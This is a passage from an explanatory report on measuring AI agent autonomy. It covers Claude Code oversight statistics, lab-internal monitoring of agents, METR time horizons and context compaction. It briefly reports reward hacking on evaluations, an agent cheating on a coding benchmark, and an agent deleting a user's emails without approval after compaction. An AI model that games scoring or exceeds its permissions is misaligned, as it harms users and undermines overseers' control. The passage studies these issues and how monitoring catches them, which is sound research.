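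The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the increase came from a small number of ambitious uses, and a typical user would not have noticed it. The 99.9th percentile slipped after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

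The rise was smooth, with no jump at each new model release, so Anthropic concluded that better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent and given it harder tasks, and the product improved. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but smoothness is fairly weak evidence for it. The curve is a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users could take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

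Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with how long agents run in practice. Comparing the two doesn't by itself show that people give models less autonomy than they can handle, since an agent might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes.

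Run time is a flawed measure of autonomy because it also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic offers a faster mode for one model that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If producing output took up all of the run time, a 45-minute turn would shrink to 18 minutes, with the same task and the same amount of supervision. Helper agents that work in parallel also shorten turns. Run time is probably most useful for estimating how much an agent might do before anyone looks at it, and counting the agent's actions as well would help with that.

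### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic explains both trends, one suggesting less supervision and the other more, as a change in how users oversee the agent. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad action before it happens, and so they seldom need to interrupt. Users who have switched approvals off monitor the agent instead and step in during or after an action if something looks wrong.

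Monitoring works well if the user notices a mistake in time and can reverse it. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email that has already reached a customer. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the API actions in its sample to be irreversible. It would make sense to keep requiring approval for irreversible actions, even where monitoring is enough for the rest.

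Interruptions became more frequent as users gained experience. They should have become rarer if experienced users had simply stopped paying attention. This counts against the bluntest version of the worry about rubber-stamping, but it leaves several other possibilities open, so it doesn't settle whether experienced users really monitor.

One possibility is that interruptions replaced refusals. Suppose new users refuse an action in eight of every 100 turns and interrupt another five, for 13 corrections. Experienced users who have switched off approvals are no longer asked to approve actions, so they can only correct the agent by interrupting it. If they interrupt nine in every 100 turns, the interruption rate has risen, but total corrections have fallen from 13 to nine. Counting refused actions as well as interruptions would show whether this happened.

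People also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their requirements. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

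The users with the most sessions are also unusual. They all signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication on February 18 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Both trends are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt. Some experienced users could be monitoring closely while others hardly look.

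In the API data, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. The lower rate is still a concern because complex tasks give an agent the most opportunities to go wrong, and single tool calls don't show whether anyone was monitoring the whole job.

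Fewer approvals are poor evidence that users are neglecting an agent, because users can approve actions without checking them. More interruptions are modest evidence that users are paying attention. A better test of either kind of oversight would be to plant known mistakes in the agent's work and record how many the user catches.

Anthropic recommends against rules that require a person to approve every action, and favors checking whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company sells the agent that such rules would slow down, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The case for letting the agent proceed and watching for trouble is weaker where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

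### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic also examined how its own employees used Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the employees' most challenging tasks doubled.

The agent seems to need less help and get better results, which is how Anthropic interprets the figures. But the two figures may not describe the same sessions, because the success rate covers only the hardest category of task. Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged which ones succeeded. The users are Anthropic employees, who are probably better than most people at knowing when to leave the agent alone.

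Interventions can fall inside Anthropic while interruptions rise with experience among the public, because the first are counted per session and the second per turn. In later data from Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session had about four turns. At an interruption rate of 9%, four turns would contain about 0.36 interruptions, roughly a tenth of the 3.3 interventions per session inside Anthropic. The employees' sessions must have been much longer, their interruptions must have been much more frequent, or the count must have included other kinds of intervention.

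### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons it stopped, as Claude classified them.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
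| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

Asking more questions on harder tasks suggests the agent has some ability to recognize its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

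The escalation rate doesn't show whether an agent asks for help on the right tasks. Suppose two agents each do the same 100 tasks, ten of which contain a problem that only a person can resolve, and each agent asks for help ten times. One asks about exactly those ten tasks, while the other asks about ten tasks that don't need a person and guesses on the ten that do. Both have an escalation rate of 10%. To compare them, an evaluator has to know which tasks needed a person, then count the problems each agent failed to ask about and the questions it didn't need to ask. These two counts are a much better test of Mirsky's requirement that a level 3 agent know when to hand back control than the overall rate is.

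### Who makes the decisions

In June 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, that looked at decisions instead of interruptions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It classed decisions as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

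On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Counting interruptions would not show this split. A user who specifies the approach in the first message and then says nothing for 20 minutes has an interruption rate of zero, but may have made most of the important choices.

Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. The agent took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

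Actions per message also rose with the user's expertise in the task, which is separate from experience with the tool. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if they know exactly which bookkeeping rules a script must enforce. Novices set off about five actions per message and experts about 12. After adjusting for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that actions per message rose 9% with each step on a five-point expertise scale. Four such steps compound to about 41%, so much of the raw gap appears to reflect other differences between the sessions.

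Experts also got better results, even though they let the agent run longer. Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. A success counted as verified only if the classifier judged the session successful and there was concrete evidence, such as passing tests. The experts' better results make it harder to dismiss long runs as carelessness, but the link between expertise and success is partly a product of the method. The classifier rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people who caught the agent's mistakes were more likely to count as experts.

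The follow-up excludes non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. These would include sessions that another program starts on a schedule, with no person in the conversation. So the figures for planning and execution leave out some of the use in which people probably step in least.

### Figures from inside the AI companies

More recent figures come from AI companies that use agents in their own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

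*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that as of September, AI had produced 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add changes to the shared code) were fully autonomous. A merge request counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The remaining 88.1% could therefore include both a change that needed three brief instructions and one where a researcher rewrote the core of the program.

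Given the gap between 91.3% and 11.9%, the share of AI-written code is a poor measure of autonomy. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* makes the same distinction for Google as a whole, where human developers review AI-generated code. If DeepMind reviews its fully autonomous merge requests in the same way, even those need human approval before they take effect.

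OpenAI counts tasks instead of code changes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), its agents completed without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success varied widely by type of work and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The remaining tasks aren't all interventions, because an agent can also fail without anyone stepping in.

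The two companies can't be ranked by these percentages. Work that took two rounds of human instruction could count as fully autonomous at DeepMind, while OpenAI's measure allows no intervention. OpenAI also sorts its tasks by length, whereas a single code change at DeepMind could be any size.

Per-session measures have another weakness when one person supervises several agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who often run several agent sessions at once. A researcher with five sessions open can give each one at most a fifth of their attention on average, and that alone might lower the interruption rate in each session.

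With enough agents, people can't do most of the monitoring themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes measures of how well the company oversees the agents on its own systems. The Chinese news site ITHome (IT之家) reported the numbers in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. That month, software checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

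A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination. People review about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged, so human oversight depends heavily on whether the software selects the right transcripts.

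## How long a task the agent can carry

A count of interventions measures how often people step in, but not how much an agent could finish on its own. Researchers usually express that amount as a length, called a horizon. The term can mean the time a task would take a person, the number of steps it requires, or the clock time an agent runs before it stops or someone steps in.

### Human time, steps and clock time

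Imagine that a museum asks an agent to merge two catalogs of its coins. A skilled cataloger would need six hours. The agent makes 140 tool calls and finishes in 25 minutes. The job's horizon can be measured in human time, agent steps or clock time.

These figures can change separately. A faster model might cut the clock time to ten minutes, and a tool that merges 50 records at once would cut the number of steps, but the job would still take the cataloger six hours. Human time is therefore a steadier basis for comparing agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it in the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length, measured in a human expert's time, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

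METR describes its time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they often write code in one attempt and have less to look up. Turn times in Claude Code are clock times, so they can't be compared directly with METR's figures.

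A long run can also consist entirely of short tasks. An agent that answers customers' emails for a month without a break may be doing tasks only a few minutes long. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

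### How small errors add up

The number of steps matters because an agent can make an error at any step. In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and a single error makes the task fail. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Chance of getting a step right | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 500 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
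|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 8% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |

Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a ten-step job, but it allows jobs ten times as long.

Repairing errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. An agent in a loop sees the result of each action, so it can notice a failed command and try something else. If it makes errors in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs half, the chance is 61%. Repairs need extra steps, though not many at this error rate. The bigger limitation is that some errors leave no visible sign and others can't be undone.

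Errors aren't independent in practice either. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would produce six identical results. GPT-5's failures depended more on the task than on chance, so rerunning an agent on a task it has failed may help little.

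### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow attempt. If two people take two and eight hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five.

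Each agent then attempts every task six times without help, within limits on tokens and time, and software scores the results. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and people review the suspicious runs.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p / (1 − p). A probability of 80%, for example, gives odds of 4 to 1. Each doubling of t raises log₂(t) by one, which lowers the log-odds by b. A larger a means a better agent, and a larger b means that its success falls more steeply on longer tasks.

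At 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = a/b. At 80% the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.386, which gives:

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/b)

For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and b = 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. The 80% horizon is 1.386 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31 halvings shorter, and 16 / 2^2.31 ≈ 3.2. With t in hours, a is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and a and b together determine the rest of the curve.

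| Time the task takes a person | Log-odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.4 | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 1.4 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 32 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 64 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

The slope in this example is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which give a slope b of about 0.56.

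The curve also falls more slowly than simple compounding would predict. A 16-hour task is as long as five 3.2-hour tasks. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of completing each of the five, it would complete all of them 33% of the time, but the curve gives 50% for the 16-hour task. Recovery from errors could explain the difference, as could failures that depend on the task rather than on luck.

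An 80% success rate is still too low for many jobs. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at just under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

METR also cautions that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, unlike most jobs. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

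### From one hour to 27 hours

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. On the new set, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, a little over four months.

The new tasks and testing software also changed the estimates for existing models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. A time horizon is therefore only meaningful for a particular set of tasks. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. Even with the larger set of tasks, the 320-minute estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a range of just under three hours to about 12 hours.

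METR was also running out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing people on more long tasks would be slow and expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

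METR's next update, on November 20, 2026, added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is about one doubling every four months, though the tasks changed during that time. Twenty-seven hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days, although *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a description of these tasks as about a work week long.

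The update also included tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these. One task was to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

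A likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when software can quickly check a solution, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't yet predict how fast models will improve at them.

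### How reliable are the numbers?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They kept the general form of the equation but replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve f that could bend wherever the data required:

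log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · f(log₂(t))

Each system has its own a, but all systems share b and the curve f. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one. A model could move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with fairly little improvement, but the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, would be much harder. The new method also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version did.

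This is a serious problem for the early part of METR's chart, since GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes falls inside the flat stretch. It matters less for current models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI. But there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks of several days, and METR would have trouble finding it because it has so few human completion times for tasks that long.

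Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which one step always represents the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius does for temperature. A model whose horizon goes from eight hours to 16 hasn't necessarily improved as much as one whose horizon goes from one hour to two. This is a good reason not to read METR's curve as the growth of intelligence. The horizon is still useful in its own units, because someone with a 16-hour task can use an estimate of how often agents complete such tasks.

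The human times are uncertain too, but METR treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. If METR's timings were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long or too short. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Such an error would hardly affect the doubling time, because it would multiply the old and new horizons by the same factor.

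METR averages completion times from successful human attempts only, which leaves out people who gave up and might have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. METR points to an error in the other direction, since professionals who already know a project would probably finish faster than the people it timed. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because their faster times would make those tasks look too short and understate recent models' horizons. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

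Some agents have done longer tasks than their horizons would suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay from early 2026, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the projects were unusually well specified. The essay also predicted that by the end of the year, agents would probably succeed more than half the time on 24-hour tasks. METR's 27 hours narrowly supports this prediction.

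### Much shorter horizons at OpenAI and Google

AI companies' figures for their own research are far lower than METR's. Faisal reports that OpenAI, in a November 18, 2026 post on how often agents complete research tasks without intervention, acknowledged that its models do worse on work its employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with those measured inside OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, while Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in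 real work, and that the gap is growing.

The last two rows below are a rough check based on OpenAI's completion rates. They come from fitting a curve of the same form as METR's to the two rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle values of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without intervention, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Completed without intervention, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
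| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's choice of 80% matters a lot. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the implied 50% horizon for October, much less than 33 times. The growth rate also depends on the threshold. The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

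Naam's benchmark figures are also indirect. He took scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converted them into time horizons. He acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure.

Another objection he lists is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask for an experiment that can't work, or for data that no longer exists. Such requests can sharply lower the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent in the earlier example would have to complete 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would drop from 3.2 hours to 39 minutes, and its 50% horizon only from 16 hours to about 10.6, although the agent would be as capable as before.

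OpenAI's measure also excludes any task in which a person intervened, even if the agent could have finished alone. METR's tests don't have this problem, since nobody is there to intervene.

These objections probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, gave six models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Similarly, Google concluded from internal results in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its AI research and development as a whole.

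Agents do complete some long tasks in real work. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail at one in five tasks that take 20 minutes, so a single horizon can't describe both results.

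### Measuring complexity instead of time

Human time is a poor guide when tasks are long for different reasons. An afternoon of copying addresses takes as long as an afternoon of negotiating a contract. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, therefore grade agents by the complexity of the tasks they can do, and they call the result autonomy. Their measure puts tasks from different benchmarks on one scale of complexity, k. An agent's autonomy is the highest k at which its success rate s(k) still meets a chosen threshold τ:

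autonomy = the largest k for which s(k) ≥ τ

For example, an agent might succeed on 95% of tasks at complexity 1, 85% at complexity 2, 60% at complexity 3 and 30% at complexity 4. Its autonomy is 2 at a threshold of 80% and 3 at a threshold of 50%. As with METR's horizons, the number means little unless it is reported with its threshold.

The definition works best if success falls steadily as complexity rises. If the same agent succeeded on 82% of tasks at complexity 4, its autonomy at the 80% threshold would be 4, even though it failed 40% of tasks at complexity 3. Evaluators could avoid this by requiring the agent to meet the threshold at every lower complexity level too.

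Wang and colleagues calculate autonomy separately for different kinds of work, skills, harnesses and models, so an agent can have one grade for office administration and another for programming. They intend the grades to help people decide how to work with an agent on a given job. Separate grades are more useful than a single horizon for someone who doesn't write software, if researchers have tested agents on that person's kind of work.

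Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto a US government database of occupations. The benchmarks concentrated heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers favor fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons, so a 27-hour horizon in software is weak evidence about how an agent would do in legal work.

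### Is this autonomy or capability?

Time horizons and complexity grades both measure capability. In METR's tests, nobody helps the agent with a five-minute task or a 20-hour one, so the human role stays the same while the difficulty of the task changes. METR says its method measures "autonomous capabilities", which is accurate if it means how well agents perform without help.

Whether that also counts as autonomy depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues' measure fits Reid and colleagues' definition, which concerns what an agent can do independently. It doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' definition, under which even a model with a 27-hour horizon has very little autonomy if its developer makes it ask permission before every action.

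Unattended run time comes closer to measuring autonomy because it reflects what people allowed an agent to do, although a slow or stuck agent also runs longer. The number of steps reflects the task and the tools rather than the human role.

Horizons are more useful for deciding how much autonomy an agent should have. If an agent has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, a manager might divide a 16-hour job into five parts and check each one before the next begins. The agent could then repeat a failed part instead of having to get the whole job right in one attempt. The gain would depend on whether the manager could recognize a bad result and whether a second attempt would go better than the first. GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks are a reason to doubt that retrying would help.

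A long horizon also doesn't show that an agent knows when to ask for help. METR writes its tasks to include all the information an agent needs, and the agent has nobody to ask. In the museum's catalogs, two entries might describe the same coin but give different owners. The agent should then stop and ask a curator, but it would get no credit for asking in a test without one.

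## Keeping work going across sessions and days

In a benchmark, an agent gets complete instructions at the start and works until it finishes or reaches a limit. A job that lasts for days is interrupted when the record of the work outgrows the model's context window, a computer restarts, a website goes down, or the person who assigned the job goes home for the night. After each interruption, a person or the harness has to get the work going again. An agent that needs a person for this isn't working for days on its own, however capable its model is.

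### Four limits that a long task outlives

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, compare the length of a task with four shorter lengths. H is the task's horizon, C is the context window, P is the lifetime of a process (a running program), A is the time between a person's visits, and F is the time between failures of something the agent depends on. A task is long in their sense if all four are much shorter than the task:

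C, P, A, F ≪ H

A larger context window raises C but doesn't change the other three, so running the agent's loop for longer is not enough for a long task.

Suppose a town archive asks an agent to index 30 years of council minutes, a job that takes nine days. The table shows who deals with each limit.

| Limit | What happens at the archive | What a person does at low autonomy | What the harness must do at high autonomy |
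|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The agent has read more minutes than one context can hold | Starts a new conversation and explains what is done and what comes next | Keep a short record outside the context and load it into each new one |
| Life of a process | The server restarts for an update on Sunday | Reopens the program and tells the agent where to resume | Save the state of the work in files and restart from them |
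| Time between visits | The archivist looks in each morning, but a question comes up at noon | Answers questions as they arise and tells the agent to continue | Start the next piece of work on a clock, apply earlier answers and save up the questions that need the archivist |
| Time between failures | The service that reads scanned pages stops responding on day three | Notices the problem and fixes it | Detect the failure, try to recover and stop if recovery keeps failing |

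Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy as the share of decisions an agent takes without a person. Moving these jobs from the person to the harness increases that share even if the model stays the same.

Long unattended tasks create three further problems. One process can't do all the work, so the agent has to delegate. Nobody checks each step, so the harness needs checks of its own. The strongest model may be too expensive to run throughout. A $3,000 budget would run a $25-an-hour model for 120 hours, little more than half of the archive's nine days.

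### What a summary loses

Most harnesses compact the context when it is about 90–95% full, replacing it with a summary that the model usually writes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on three benchmarks, in which agents reproduce research papers, rebuild a program from scratch or train a small language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored nearly the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on the research-paper benchmark when the harness compacted early.

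The summaries also left out rules the agent was supposed to follow, which the scores didn't measure. In the programming benchmark, the first message gives the agent three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that drops out once is unlikely to return. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

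An agent can recover most other information by rereading its own files. A half-finished program shows what the agent has built so far, but not that the user banned internet access. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions with 269 user instructions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

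Losing a rule doesn't always lead an agent to break it. In the programming benchmark, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing cause and effect. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of those sessions.

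The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but an agent can also ignore an instruction it still has.

In the study's larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% of all instructions in the real coding sessions. These tests mostly used smaller models and typically placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, often assembled from unrelated conversations. Users of a coding agent may mention an important rule more than once, which makes summaries more likely to keep it. The 17% figure probably underestimates how many instructions a good coding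 agent would keep, but even 81% is too low for a rule such as "never delete anything without asking".

The most effective remedy in *Lost in Context Compaction* was to keep these instructions out of the summary. A separate step extracts them, stores them and adds them back after each compaction. More than 90% of the instructions survived, and in test questions the model then chose the action that followed the instruction 93–96% of the time.

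### State files and restarts

A summary is lost if the process holding it dies, so Nijkamp and colleagues require that everything the agent needs also be stored outside any context. Their agent's main session, the driver, keeps a short file called a checkpoint, which describes the current state of the work. The driver rewrites this file instead of adding to it, and cites the source file for every number. A separate append-only journal records events as they happen. The harness doesn't let a driver session end until the driver has written the checkpoint.

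After a restart or a compaction, the driver first reads the checkpoint, then the human's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and a record of each experiment in progress. If the journal is newer than the checkpoint, the driver follows the journal. At the archive, a checkpoint from 3:00 might list 1,200 finished documents, while the journal lists 14 more finished before the server failed at 3:10. The next session would start with document 1,215.

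Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, but scores were no better than with an ordinary summary. On the research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete record probably helps little if the agent doesn't consult it at the right time or search it for the right things.

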